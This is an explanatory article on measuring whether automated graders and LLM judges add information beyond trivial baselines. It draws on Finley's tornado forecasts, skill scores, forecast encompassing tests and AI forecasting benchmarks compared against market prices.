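# Testing whether automated evaluators add information beyond trivial baselines

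## What does it mean for an evaluator to add information?

Automated evaluation uses programs, called graders, to judge the output of AI systems. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of a system's performance. This logic can be very simple, such as a check that an answer matches an expected string. OpenAI offers developers graders that measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference text, and others that prompt a second language model to return a score. A large language model (LLM) used this way is called an LLM judge.

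Developers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are human judgments or known correct answers for the same items. They usually report the percentage of verdicts that match, but a high percentage can mean very little. If 95 of every 100 answers are correct, a program that marks everything correct without reading it will agree with the labels 95% of the time. Meteorologists ran into this problem with tornado forecasts in 1884, and most of what they worked out then applies unchanged to graders.

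### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Each one stated whether conditions in a district over the coming hours, usually eight, were favorable for tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode, pooled all 2,803 forecasts in one table:

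| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after the results appeared, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Gilbert argued that Finley had treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, even though tornadoes were very rare.

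Gilbert's imaginary forecaster is a baseline, a simple predictor that any more elaborate one should outperform. It exploits the base rate, the share of cases with a given label. Tornadoes struck in 51 of the 2,803 cases, a base rate of 1.8%.

Finley's forecasts differ from the constant forecast of "never" only on the 100 occasions when Finley predicted a tornado. Finley was right on 28 of those and the constant forecast was right on the other 72, so the constant forecast was right 44 more times overall (2,752 versus 2,708). In general, a yes-or-no forecaster is more accurate than "never" only if more than half of the forecaster's alarms come true, which is hard to achieve for an event that happens in fewer than 2 cases out of 100.

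Finley's forecasts still contained information about tornadoes. A tornado followed 28% of his alarms but only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after an alarm. The constant forecast is the same every day, so it can't distinguish the days when a tornado is more likely.

### Measures from the same table

The hit rate is the share of actual events that the forecaster called. Finley's was 28 out of 51, or 0.55. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-events for which the forecaster raised an alarm: 72 out of 2,752, or 0.03. (Meteorologists also use a false alarm *ratio*, the share of alarms that came to nothing, which for Finley was 0.72. The similar names cause a good deal of confusion.)

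Someone who raises alarms at random on, say, 10% of days will in the long run raise them before 10% of tornadoes and 10% of quiet days, so their hit rate will equal their false-alarm rate. The two rates are also equal for a constant forecast, at 0 for "never" and 1 for "always". A hit rate well above the false-alarm rate is therefore a sign of information. Finley's hit rate was about twenty times his false-alarm rate. In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed the difference between the two rates as a measure of success and calculated it as 0.523 for Finley.

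Accuracy mixes these rates in proportions that the base rate fixes:

accuracy = base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Finley's accuracy is 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974 = 0.966. Cases without a tornado make up more than 98% of the weight, so a forecaster could miss every tornado and lose less than two percentage points of accuracy. If tornadoes had occurred in half the cases, the same two rates would have given an accuracy of 76%, and Gilbert's constant forecast of no tornado would have scored 50%.

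That 76% is Finley's balanced accuracy, the average of his accuracy on positive cases (0.549) and on negative cases (0.974). Every constant forecast scores 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends the measure for choosing between LLM judges, for a reason similar to Gilbert's. In safety tests, one label is often rare, so a judge can reach high accuracy by predicting the common one. The drawback of balanced accuracy is that it weights errors by how rare each class is, not by how much harm they do. Finley's data had 54 quiet cases for every tornado, so one missed tornado counts as much as 54 false alarms.

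Many graders return a score instead of a verdict, and the usual measure for these is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves. For scores of a model's confidence, *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) describes the AUC more simply as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average. Finley's forecasts have only two levels, so many pairs tie, and each tie conventionally counts as half. If one tornado case and one quiet case are drawn at random, the probability is 0.535 that Finley forecast a tornado for the first and none for the second, and 0.454 that he gave both the same forecast. The AUC is therefore 0.535 + 0.454/2 = 0.76, which equals the balanced accuracy, as it always does for a two-level forecast.

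Finally, correlation measures how closely forecasts and outcomes move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. For a two-by-two table, "tornado" counts as 1 and "no tornado" as 0 in both forecasts and outcomes. Finley's correlation is 0.38. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle arrived at its square, 0.142, by a different method shortly after Peirce. Like accuracy, correlation depends on the base rate. If tornadoes occurred in half the cases, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a correlation of 0.58.

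### The same table for a grader

A grader that marks answers right or wrong fills in the same four cells. Here the event is that the answer is correct according to the reference labels. A hit is a correct answer the grader passes, a false alarm is a wrong answer it passes, and a miss is a correct answer it fails. The AI literature often calls the hit rate sensitivity, and 1 minus the false-alarm rate specificity.

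*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, contains such a table. An LLM judge and human raters both marked answers by the model GPT-4o. Of all the answers, 61.2% were hits, 0.9% false alarms, 10.8% misses and 27.1% correct negatives. Beside Finley's results they look like this:

| | Finley | LLM judge in *Beyond Case Law* |
|---|---|---|
| Event | tornado | correct answer |
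| Base rate | 1.8% | 72.0% |
| Accuracy (agreement) | 96.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy of the best constant | 98.2% | 72.0% |
| Hit rate | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Correlation | 0.38 | 0.76 |

The judge agrees with its labels less often than Finley's forecasts agreed with the weather, but it is much more informative. Its agreement rate is 16 points higher than it would be from always giving the single best answer, while Finley's was 1.6 points lower.

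The single agreement figure also hides which way a grader errs. This judge is strict. It passed 62.1% of the answers where humans passed 72.0%, and anyone who read its pass rate as GPT-4o's accuracy would be ten points too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) works through this bias and gives the limiting case of a judge that calls every response correct: the model under test then scores 100%, whatever its true accuracy. The direction of error varies a lot between judges that look equally good. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to 600 hard exam questions. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, but switching from one model to another could move the share of errors that were wrongly passed answers by as much as 56 percentage points. (The 96.5% is a little flattering, since for most items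 the reference label was the near-unanimous verdict of the judges themselves.)

LLM evaluators can have exactly Finley's problem. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) tested whether LLMs could replace the people who check a grammar benchmark for bad labels. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which the benchmark's designers consider acceptable, and the checker picks the better one. In 19 of 348 English pairs, at most half of the human judges preferred the intended sentence, so accepting every label would agree with the human majority about 94.5% of the time. Three LLMs agreed with the majority 93.7%, 94.0% and 95.3% of the time, and detected between 9% and 20% of the bad labels. A single human judge agreed only 86.9% of the time but detected 47%. The LLM with the highest agreement, Gemini 3.8 Flash, detected the fewest. It still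 did better than flagging pairs at random, since 36% of the pairs it flagged were bad, compared with 5.5% of all pairs. All of these detection figures are rough because there were only 19 bad pairs to find.

Many researchers never measure how well their automated judge agrees with humans. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used an automated judge to decide whether an answer was correct. Of those, 23% checked the judge against humans. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of the wider literature on text generation, which found that fewer than 8% of studies with an LLM judge did this check.

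### Better than chance, better than a baseline, and adding to a baseline

"The grader is informative" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Earlier versions of all three appear in the papers that Murphy collected.

A grader is *better than chance* if its verdicts match the reference labels more often than unrelated verdicts would. Its hit rate then exceeds its false-alarm rate, and its AUC is above 0.5. Gilbert and Doolittle applied this idea by subtracting the hits that a random forecaster could expect. Finley had 28 hits from 100 alarms, while a random forecaster could expect about 2 at the base rate of 1.8%.

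A grader is *better than a given baseline* if it gets a higher score on the same items. The meteorologist H. H. Clayton wrote in 1889 that forecasts have value only as far as they do better than stating "easily ascertained climatic facts". Forecasters now express that margin as a skill score. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by working meteorologists, warns that random chance is usually not the best forecast to compare with.

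A grader *adds to a baseline* if someone who already has the baseline can predict the labels better by also consulting the grader. Clayton came close to this definition in 1891 when he asked how far a prediction goes beyond what the average person gathers from "the ordinary portents of the sky". In his example, the forecast adds to the baseline if it improves the expectations of someone who has already looked at the sky.

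Finley's forecasts were better than chance and added information to the constant baseline, even though they were less accurate than it. Someone who knew only the base rate would put the risk of a tornado at 1.8% every day. With Finley's forecasts, they could put it at 28% on days when he forecast one and 0.9% on the rest. This improvement doesn't show up in accuracy, because 28% is still below one half and the best yes-or-no call remains "no". A grader adds information to a constant baseline exactly when it is better than chance, because a constant contains nothing about individual cases that the grader could merely repeat.

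When the baseline is itself informative, a grader can beat chance without adding information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 answers are correct, including 70 of the 100 long answers and 30 of the 100 short ones. A baseline that passes the long answers and fails the short ones is right 70% of the time. Now take a grader that in effect responds only to length, but inconsistently, passing 90 long answers and 10 short ones regardless of whether they are correct. It is right 66% of the time, well above chance. But 70% of the long answers it passes are correct, and so are 70% of the long answers it fails, so its verdicts add nothing for someone who already knows the lengths. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes the general point that when a predictor that reads only surface form does as well as a careful human on a set of labels, agreement with those labels is uninformative,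 however high it is.

Beating a baseline does not guarantee adding information to it either. Always forecasting "no tornado" was more accurate than Finley's forecasts, but combining that constant forecast with his could not have improved them. Similarly, if a baseline passes answers over 50 words when a cutoff of 200 would fit the labels better, a grader that merely applies the better cutoff will beat it using only word count. This can happen only when the baseline makes poor use of its input. A grader that reliably beats the best possible prediction from length must be using something besides length.

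An evaluator can also add information while scoring below the baseline, which is common and easy to overlook. For example, another grader might ignore length and pass 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, among both the long and the short answers in the same set of 200. Its accuracy is 65%, below the baseline's 70% and the 66% of the grader that responded only to length. But among the long answers, 82% of those it passes are correct, compared with 57% of those it fails. Among the short answers, the figures are 46% and 20%. A developer who already knows each answer's length should prefer this grader, because the length-only grader adds nothing, even though it has the higher accuracy.

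## How do forecasters measure improvement over a naive prediction?

Accuracy did not measure the information in Finley's forecasts. To address this problem, forecasters now score probabilities instead of yes-or-no calls and compare the score with that of a naive forecast.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters average these scores over many events, and a lower average is better. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

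The logarithmic score uses only the probability *p* that the forecaster gave to what happened. It equals −log₂ *p*, measured in bits, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 1 bit whether or not the event happens.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log score of 4.3 bits. A forecast of 0.1% would have had a slightly worse Brier score, 1.00, but a much worse log score, 10 bits. A forecast of 0% would have had an infinite log score.

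Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The forecaster has no control over the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

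Scoring forecasts by their absolute distance from the outcome, rather than the squared distance, is not proper. Someone who believes the chance is 70% and reports 70% can expect an average error of 0.42, but reporting 100% would cut it to 0.30. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain this flaw in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, but the Brier Index they propose has the same flaw. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives 50 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. They wrote that it was proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader pointed out that for a single forecast the index equals 100 × (1 − absolute distance), and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the post, conceded the error. The rankings were unaffected.

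### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.158 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the events were. The skill score compares it with the score of a baseline on the same events:

skill score = (score − baseline score) / (perfect score − baseline score)

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the baseline, and negative for one that does worse. Since a perfect Brier score is 0, the Brier skill score equals 1 − (Brier score / baseline Brier score).

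In an invented example, a forecaster gives the chance of rain each day for a week in a town where it rains on 40% of days. The baseline forecast is 40% every day.

| Day | Forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80% | rain | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Tuesday | 60% | rain | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Wednesday | 30% | dry | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Thursday | 10% | dry | 0.01 | 0.16 |
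| Friday | 70% | dry | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | 0.240 |

The forecaster's score is 0.082 better than the baseline's, and a perfect forecaster's would be 0.240 better. The skill score is 0.082 / 0.240 = 0.34, so the forecaster achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the baseline.

The same calculation gives Finley credit for his information. Replace each of his alarms with 28% and each "no tornado" with 0.9%, the shares that a tornado actually followed, and the average Brier score is 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for always saying 1.8%. The skill score is 0.142, the same number that Doolittle reached in 1884. (This is no coincidence: when the probabilities match the observed frequencies, the Brier skill score equals the squared correlation.)

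*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) argues against reporting skill scores at all. Nobody can measure the present state of the atmosphere exactly, so a perfect score is usually out of reach, and a low skill score may only mean that the event is hard to predict. The skill score is also a ratio, which makes it biased in small samples. In one example, two forecasts of a quantity like temperature have errors of the same typical size, yet the expected skill score of one relative to the other is 1 − N/(N − 2), where N is the number of forecasts. With ten forecasts that is −0.25, although the true difference is zero. Wheatcroft recommends reporting the difference between the two average scores instead, which does not have this bias. Skill scores can also give forecasters a reason to hedge, and they can mislead when someone pools results from places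 with different base rates.

When all forecasters answer the same questions, neither the ratio nor the difference changes their ranking. Subtracting the baseline's score, for example, takes the same amount off every forecaster's score. The choice of baseline does determine who scores above zero.

### Climatology, persistence and Murphy's combination

Meteorologists use two standard naive forecasts. Climatology is the long-run average for the place and season, like the 40% above. Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

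If Sunday was wet in the invented week, persistence predicts rain for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday and dry weather for Thursday and Friday. It is wrong only on Wednesday, so its Brier score is 0.20, and the forecaster's skill score relative to it is 0.21 instead of 0.34. Averaging the two naive forecasts gives a 70% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. This mixture has a Brier score of 0.15, slightly better than the forecaster's, so the skill score falls to −0.05, even though the forecaster's predictions are the same in all three comparisons.

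Mixing climatology and persistence generally gives a smaller error than using either alone. For a quantity such as temperature, the advantage depends on the correlation *r* between one value and the next. In units of the quantity's variance, the mean squared error is 1 for climatology and 2(1 − *r*) for persistence. The best mixture puts weight *r* on the latest value and 1 − *r* on the long-run average, and its error is 1 − *r*².

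| Correlation *r* | Climatology | Persistence | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Persistence is the better of the two simple methods when *r* is above 0.5, and the mixture is better than both when *r* is between 0 and 1. A forecast with an error of 0.60 at *r* = 0.5 has a skill score of 0.40 relative to either simple method but only 0.20 relative to the mixture.

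Murphy (1992) noted in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* that forecasters generally agreed the baseline should be the most accurate naive method available. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when persistence beats climatology, and that a linear combination of the two beats both. Murphy found it surprising that this knowledge had little if any effect on their choice of baseline, and warned that many published skill scores would fall if the combination were the baseline.

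Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, suggests using as the baseline whatever forecast people would fall back on if the one under test were unavailable. He tested forecasts of average European summer temperature over 27 years, using an extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities. The forecasts scored 0.138, climatology 0.215, and a baseline that also used the previous summer's temperature 0.179, so the skill score was 0.36 relative to climatology and 0.23 relative to the better baseline. Siegert calls the better baseline "persistence", but it puts a weight of only 0.55 on the previous summer, so it is a mixture of the kind Murphy recommended.

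The best freely available forecast also changes over time. In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) derived temperature forecasts for seven American cities from betting prices on the exchange Kalshi. After the first hour of trading, the typical error (root-mean-square error) of these forecasts was about 10% smaller than that of the best single public forecast. A new weather model that beats climatology, or even the official forecast, may therefore still be less informative than the betting prices.

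### The same idea in economics

Economists usually compare their forecasts with persistence, which they call the no-change or random-walk forecast. Henri Theil's U statistic divides the root-mean-square error of a forecast by that of the no-change forecast, so a value below 1 means the forecast is better than assuming no change. The skill score for mean squared error, with persistence as the baseline, is 1 − U², so a U of 0.9 corresponds to a skill score of 0.19. (Theil used the letter U for more than one statistic, and this is the one that measures improvement over a baseline.)

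The mean absolute scaled error, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in 2006, works similarly but uses absolute errors. It divides the forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of one-step-ahead no-change forecasts on the earlier data used to fit the model. If a shop's weekly sales changed by 20 units on average in the earlier data and a forecast is off by 15 on average, the scaled error is 0.75. Unlike a percentage error, this measure still works when sales in some weeks are zero. But the denominator comes from the earlier data, so if sales have since become more erratic, a forecast can score above 1 and still be better than the no-change forecast over the same weeks.

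In a well-known use of the no-change baseline, Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested the leading economic models of exchange rates on the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound, one to twelve months ahead. They gave the models the actual later values of inputs such as interest rates and money supply, which a real forecaster would have had to predict too. Even so, the models did no better than predicting that the rate would stay the same. The models had fitted past data well, which had made them look informative.

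### Is the difference larger than noise?

In the invented week, the forecaster beat climatology by 0.082, but the margin rests on five days. The standard test of such a margin is due to Diebold and Mariano, who published it in 1995. It starts from the difference between the two scores on each event. If *d* is the average difference over *n* events, the test statistic is

*d* / √(*V* / *n*)

where *V* is the variance of the individual differences, plus an adjustment for correlation between neighboring ones. When neither method is really better, the statistic will be between about −2 and 2 in 95% of large samples. The adjustment matters because successive forecasts often share the same surprises. A sudden recession, for example, spoils several overlapping one-year forecasts at once, and someone who treated these as separate failures would be overconfident in the result.

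Taking differences also removes much of the noise from some events being harder to forecast than others, since a hard event usually worsens both scores. For the five rain forecasts, the differences are 0.32, 0.20, 0.07, 0.15 and −0.33. Their average is 0.082, with a standard error of about 0.11 if we ignore correlation between days, so the apparent skill could easily be luck.

Real comparisons can also have too few questions to show which forecaster is better. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were clearly behind, by 20.03 points over 93 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.41 to 28.63. In spring 2026, they were 1.25 points behind over 99 questions, and the interval ran from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Those 99 questions were too few to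 separate the teams, so the result doesn't show that they were equal. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the example of another system, whose developers compared it with the market consensus on 64 live questions and also said that 64 were not enough.

### Bits gained per forecast

The difference between the forecaster's log score and the baseline's measures how much more likely the forecaster considered the actual outcome. If the forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 80% and the baseline gave it 40%, the forecaster gained log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. Each additional bit doubles the ratio between the two probabilities. The gain is negative when the forecaster gave the outcome a lower probability than the baseline did.

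In the invented week, the forecaster's log score averages 0.69 bits and climatology's 0.97, a gain of 0.28 bits per forecast. Over the five days the gain totals 1.39 bits, so the forecaster gave the week's actual sequence of weather 2^1.39 ≈ 2.6 times the probability that climatology did. A bettor would have multiplied their money by the same factor if they had bet all of it each day at odds set by climatology, split between "rain" and "dry" in proportion to the forecaster's probabilities.

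Finley's forecasts, converted to 28% and 0.9% as before, gain an average of 0.032 bits per forecast over the constant 1.8%. The constant's log score is only 0.131 bits, because most days have no tornado and the outcome is rarely in doubt. Finley therefore removed about a quarter of the uncertainty that the base rate left. Some authors use natural logarithms and report the gain in nats, which convert to bits when divided by 0.693.

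### Language models as forecasters

AI systems now make such forecasts too, and how good their results look depends heavily on the baseline. The main benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, includes a new set of 500 yes-or-no questions about future events every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from data series such as stock prices and inflation rates.

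The simplest baseline is to predict 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25, where 0 is perfect. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger used it in October 2025 to put scores in context in *How well can large language models predict the future?* OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, closing 60% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 and closed 68%.

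The best AI systems have since caught up with the human baseline. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, and that one, from the startup Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for differences in question difficulty. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that the Metaculus bots finished only 0.26 points behind the professionals in their latest contest, a gap that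 chance could easily explain.

A market price is a harder baseline to beat than always predicting 50%. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a study of about a million questions in which events with a forecast probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time. This calibration alone wouldn't make the price hard to beat, since always predicting the base rate is also calibrated, but prices also separate likely events from unlikely ones. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five percentage points of 0 or 100.

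ForecastBench includes a recent price in the prompt for many of its entrants, and some models simply copy it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis from August, therefore calculated what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. On the Brier Index, the results for market questions were:

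| Forecaster or baseline | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price in the prompt, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The test models with access to the price close about 59% of the gap between always predicting 50% and forecasting perfectly. Their skill score relative to the price itself is about −0.20, so they would have done better by copying the price exactly. The score of 51.5 comes from models without search or other tools, so it is weak evidence of what the best systems could do without the price.

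Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. The test was slightly harsh because it used the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days newer than the one in the prompts. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market. Dominus considers these results worth reporting because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis, but we would expect about two such successes by chance alone.

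Some AI forecasters have also made money by betting against market prices, which directly tests whether their forecasts improve on the market's. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch ran a portfolio on Kalshi that grew by 6% between June and September. A few months of profit at one firm is weak evidence, though, since firms that lose money have less reason to publicize it.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the forecasting company Vaticinus, measures in bits how much better one can predict outcomes from the market price and a model's forecast together than from the price alone. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench and about 371,000 forecasts, the average gain was about 0.0014 bits per forecast, with no improvement between 2024 and 2026. For human superforecasters it was about 0.13 bits, although that figure comes from a single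 round in 2024. Systems that outside teams submitted with their own research tools did somewhat better than the standard models, but Vaticinus considers this difference too fragile to count as a finding.

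## How can one tell whether a grader adds to what the baseline already shows?

The comparison that Vaticinus made with market prices also works for measuring a grader's added information:

1. Collect answers with reference labels. For each answer, record the baseline, such as its length, and the grader's score.
2. On some of the answers, fit a model that predicts the label from the baseline alone. The usual choice is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.
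3. On the same answers, fit a combined model that also has the grader's score as an input.
4. Test both models on the remaining answers. The combined model's improvement over the baseline model is the added information.

Statisticians call this a nested comparison because the baseline model is the combined model with the grader's weight set to zero.

### Two graders with almost the same correlation

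Suppose that the length of an answer has a correlation of 0.40 with the reference labels. The square of a correlation is the share of variance explained, so length explains 16% of the variance in the labels. A developer is choosing between two graders:

| | Length | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the labels | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with length | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
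| Variance explained alone | 16% | 13% | 12% |
| Variance explained together with length | | 16% | 28% |

Grader A adds no information beyond length, while grader B raises the share of variance explained from 16% to 28%. Their correlations with the labels alone would suggest that the two graders are equally good, or that A is slightly better.

If *g* is the grader's correlation with the labels, *b* is the baseline's, and *c* is the correlation between grader and baseline, the increase in explained variance is

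(*g* − *bc*)² / (1 − *c*²)

The product *bc* is the correlation the grader would have with the labels if length were its only connection to them. For Grader A this is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, which equals its actual correlation, so the increase is zero. For Grader B the product is zero, and the increase is 0.35² = 0.12.

A grader's correlation with the labels can also understate its value. Suppose length has no correlation with the labels, and a grader has a correlation of 0.50 with the labels and 0.60 with length because it favors long answers. The grader alone explains 25% of the variance in the labels, but the grader and length together explain 39%, because the combined model gives length a negative weight, which cancels the grader's bias.

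These gains assume that the developer weights the two scores optimally. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (2017), a study of personnel selection, shows that the benefit of a second predictor can disappear or turn negative when employers use other weights, such as equal ones. A grader with a correlation of 0.10 with the labels and none with length would raise the explained share from 16% to 17% in a regression. A simple average of the two standardized scores would explain only 12.5%, so a developer who averages them would do better to use length alone.

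### Origins in psychology and economics

Psychologists call this kind of improvement incremental validity. According to *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003), Lee Sechrest proposed the concept in 1963. He argued that a test meant for practical use should improve on predictions from information that psychologists collect anyway, not just on chance. That information included at least a brief case history, simple biographical data and a short interview. Ideally, the test should also improve on cheaper tests.

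Few psychologists took up the proposal at first. A 1984 review found only 32 suitable studies. In those, biographical data and a standard personality questionnaire improved some predictions, but the inkblot test gave inconsistent results. Adding a videotape of an interview to its transcript did not help.

Economists developed the same idea separately and call it forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if the other contains no useful information that the first lacks. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed a test that needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so people without access to the models can apply it. The test checks whether one forecast can predict the other's errors. In an artificial example from The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, the better of two forecasts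 predicted the errors of the worse one, but not the other way around, so the worse forecast was redundant.

Fair and Shiller (1990), in *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models*, used a regression of the outcome on both forecasts:

outcome = α + β × (forecast 1) + γ × (forecast 2) + error

For a grader, the outcome is the reference label, forecast 1 is the baseline and forecast 2 is the grader's score. The coefficients then have these meanings:

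- If γ is zero and β is not, the grader adds nothing to the baseline.
- If β is zero and γ is not, the grader already contains everything useful in the baseline.
- If neither is zero, each contains information that the other lacks.
- If both are zero, neither is useful, and α is simply the average outcome.

When the two inputs are almost identical, the regression can't separate their effects, so the estimated weight on each becomes very uncertain.

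A forecaster can add information about one quantity and none about another. In *Information Content of DSGE Forecasts*, Fair (2018) tested theory-based models of the American economy against simple extrapolations from past values. For economic growth two quarters ahead, the New York Fed model's weight was 1.12, nearly seven times its standard error, while the extrapolation's weight was not significantly different from zero. For the price level, the model's weight was −0.01 and the extrapolation's was 0.61. A grader that adds information about factual accuracy may likewise add none about tone, so developers need to test each use separately.

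A negative coefficient does not necessarily mean that an input is bad. In an example from Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, one forecaster makes the best possible use of early information, X₁. Another issues a forecast later, when new information X₂ is available, but gives it only a third of the weight it deserves. The best forecast would be X₁ + X₂, and the regression can recover it exactly:

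3 × (X₁ + X₂/3) − 2 × X₁ = X₁ + X₂

The early forecast was the best anyone could have made at the time, but it gets a weight of −2 because the combination uses it to correct the later forecast.

### Better calibration can look like added information

A grader can beat a baseline without adding any information if its probabilities are better calibrated. In the earlier example, 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are correct. An overconfident baseline gives every long answer a 95% chance of being correct and every short one 5%. A grader that also uses only length gives 70% and 30%.

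| | Brier score | Log score (bits) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (95% and 5%) | 0.273 | 1.35 | 0.70 |
| Grader (70% and 30%) | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Baseline after recalibration | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The grader's skill score relative to the baseline is high, at 0.23, only because the baseline is so overconfident that always saying 50% would have beaten it. To recalibrate the baseline, a developer can check how often answers with each baseline probability are correct and substitute those frequencies. This changes 95% to 70% and 5% to 30%, and the grader's advantage disappears. The AUC is the same in all three rows because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

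The nested comparison recalibrates the baseline automatically, because it fits a weight and a constant to the baseline before adding the grader. Some versions of the encompassing test omit this step. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) compares Fair and Shiller's regression with two common alternatives, fixing the baseline's weight at 1 and requiring the two weights to add up to 1. In simulations where the baseline forecast made poor use of the information behind it, Fair and Shiller's regression correctly gave a useless rival forecast a weight of zero, but both alternatives gave it a nonzero weight. The baseline's weight therefore has to be free to vary.

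The combined model also recalibrates the grader's scores, so a grader whose scores are badly scaled can still show plenty of added information. A developer has to recalibrate the scores to benefit from that information.

### Added information in bits

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, defined information in terms of what a limited predictor can do with it. One first chooses a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information in an input is the improvement in the best log score that the family can achieve when it has access to that input. Hewitt and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to information beyond a baseline:

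conditional usable information = (best log score from the baseline) − (best log score from the baseline and the grader)

A positive difference means the grader adds information beyond the baseline. This is the nested comparison, measured by log score. Hewitt and colleagues used this comparison to study what the internal layers of a language model encode about each word, beyond what the word shows out of context. They found information about parts of speech in deeper layers than earlier methods had suggested.

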